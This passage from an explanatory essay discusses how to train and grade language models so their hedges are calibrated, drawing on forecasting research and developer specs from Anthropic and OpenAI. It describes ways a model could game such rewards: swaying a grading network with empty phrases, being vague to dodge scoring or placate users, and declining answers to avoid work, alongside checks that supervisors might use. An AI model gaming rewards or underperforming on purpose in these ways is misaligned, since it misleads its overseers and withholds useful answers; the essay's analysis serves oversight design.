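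Band and colleagues didn't want people or a large language model to read every passage during training, so they trained a smaller network to do it. The network first extracts the possible answers from the passage and then gives each one a probability. Answers the passage doesn't mention get zero. Without this restriction, a reader who already knew the answer could make an empty passage look informative.

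The trained model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, helped both human and simulated readers make better-calibrated forecasts than models trained only for factual accuracy did, and it was about as accurate. However, a model trained this way could still learn phrases that sway the reading network but mean little to people, so people have to keep checking. It could also write passages that are precise about whatever the reader is likely to be asked and vague about everything else, so the questions need to be hard to predict.

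A long record is much easier to get from a model than from an analyst, because a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. But the record applies only to that model and that type of question. Liu and Cohan, for example, found GPT-5's hedges much harder to interpret on a new set of questions. A new version of a model may also use the same words differently, which would make the old version's record a poor guide.

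The last remedy is consequences. Training attaches a reward to every answer, while most pundits never face consequences that consistently. But if a supervisor leaves a model's unscorable answers out of the average, the model can avoid a bad score by being vague, as analysts and pundits can. Those answers therefore need a penalty too. The size of the penalty matters, but the human cases don't show what it should be for a model.

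### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules that bear on noncommittal answers. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. It prohibits "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given "to avoid controversy or to placate people". It also calls for calibrated uncertainty, including admissions of ignorance, so the ban doesn't cover honest doubt.

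This distinction is the right one, but it defines the fault by its motive, and a grader sees only the wording. A supervisor might be able to test for the motive indirectly by asking the same question twice, once from a user who has expressed a strong opinion and once from a user who hasn't. If the model is vague with the first user and clear with the second, lack of knowledge can't explain the vagueness.

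OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A grader who knows the right answer can apply this ranking without guessing at the model's motives.

Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how much better each result is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose a grader gives 4 points for a flat right answer, 3 for a hedged right answer, 2 for no answer, 1 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 for a flat wrong answer. If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is 4*p* for answering flatly, 1 + 2*p* for hedging and 2 for not answering. Answering flatly is best when *p* is above 50 percent, and not answering is best when it is below. Hedging is never the best choice, even though the grader has followed the ranking exactly. If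 a flat wrong answer instead loses 4 points, hedging is best when *p* is between 50 and about 83 percent.

In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the model replies that it isn't really sure and that it's hard to say. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation because it is too vague. The preferred answer also admits uncertainty, noting that neither company has confirmed anything, but it tells the user what reports suggest and offers a possible reason.

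The same document told models to express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This may suit most chatbot users, but it gives up the numerical estimates that made forecasting tournaments work. A developer could follow the Canadian intelligence unit's example by collecting numbers during training and showing users only words, but would then need to check the words against the numbers.

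In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganized the whole document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance, so the 2025 advice on percentages may no longer apply.

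The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) he complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. For noncommittal answers, the difficult case is probably when a model has a 60 percent chance of being right and the user wants a yes or a no.

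The two developers also seem to differ about hedging when models are asked about their own consciousness or experiences. The 2025 Spec instructed models not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, notes under the heading "Excessive uncertainty about experiences" that the model often hedges when asked about its own experiences. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, an essay about the risk of training a model to express doubts that don't match its beliefs, includes the passage. Because nobody knows the right answer, a supervisor can't show that this hedging is excessive by checking it against the truth, though inconsistent answers would be a warning sign.

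### Leaving room for "this cannot be estimated"

Supervisors who punish every hedge will get falsely confident answers. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts half a point for any hedge or refusal. A model with a 5 percent chance of being right scores highest on average by stating its guess as fact. Even without the deduction, guessing would score better on average than declining, because a wrong answer and a refusal would both get 0.

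A Brier reward solves this for a question that has an answer, because the model can guess and state its confidence as "5 percent", but not for a question with no clear meaning, such as whether Norland will face "a serious crisis". A model that replies "35 percent" to that question is inventing a precise probability for an undefined event. It should be able to say that the event needs defining and offer an estimate for something more specific, such as the prime minister leaving office.

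A model also has no basis for answering some well-defined questions. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of 32 characters that a computer can calculate easily but nobody can guess. The acceptable reply is that the model isn't sure, with a recommendation to use a tool that computes the hash. Adding "I believe" to a wrong hash counts as a violation. Saying that the model isn't sure is clearer than Sherman Kent's unmodified "possible", which readers could easily mistake for an estimate.

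The Spec is stricter about refusals that show no effort. On a hard mathematics problem, answering "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while describing the failed attempts and then admitting defeat is only a minor fault. That seems about right, because the user can check the failed attempts, and having to describe them makes it harder to decline out of habit.

A supervisor could also give a small fixed reward for declining to answer. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² points on average, so if declining earns 0.04 points, a model should decline when its chance of being right is below 20 percent. Raising the reward for declining to 0.25 points would move that threshold to 50 percent, and the model would withhold many answers that a user could have used with care. The right reward for declining depends on how much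 harm a wrong answer would do, which is presumably much more for a drug dose than for a film trivia question.

A model can abuse a reward for declining to answer, so supervisors have to check how it uses the option. One way would be to plant questions whose difficulty is known. Suppose a supervisor mixes in 100 questions that other systems answer well and 100 that nobody could answer, such as the contents of a sealed envelope. A model that declines 5 of the first group and 95 of the second is using the option properly. A model that declines 50 of each is avoiding work, or at least can't tell the groups apart. For now, the idea rests on an analogy with the advice that agencies should report how many of their forecasts they couldn't score. The check would also be least reliable on questions that nobody else can answer but the model might, which are the ones that led supervisors to use consistency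 checks.
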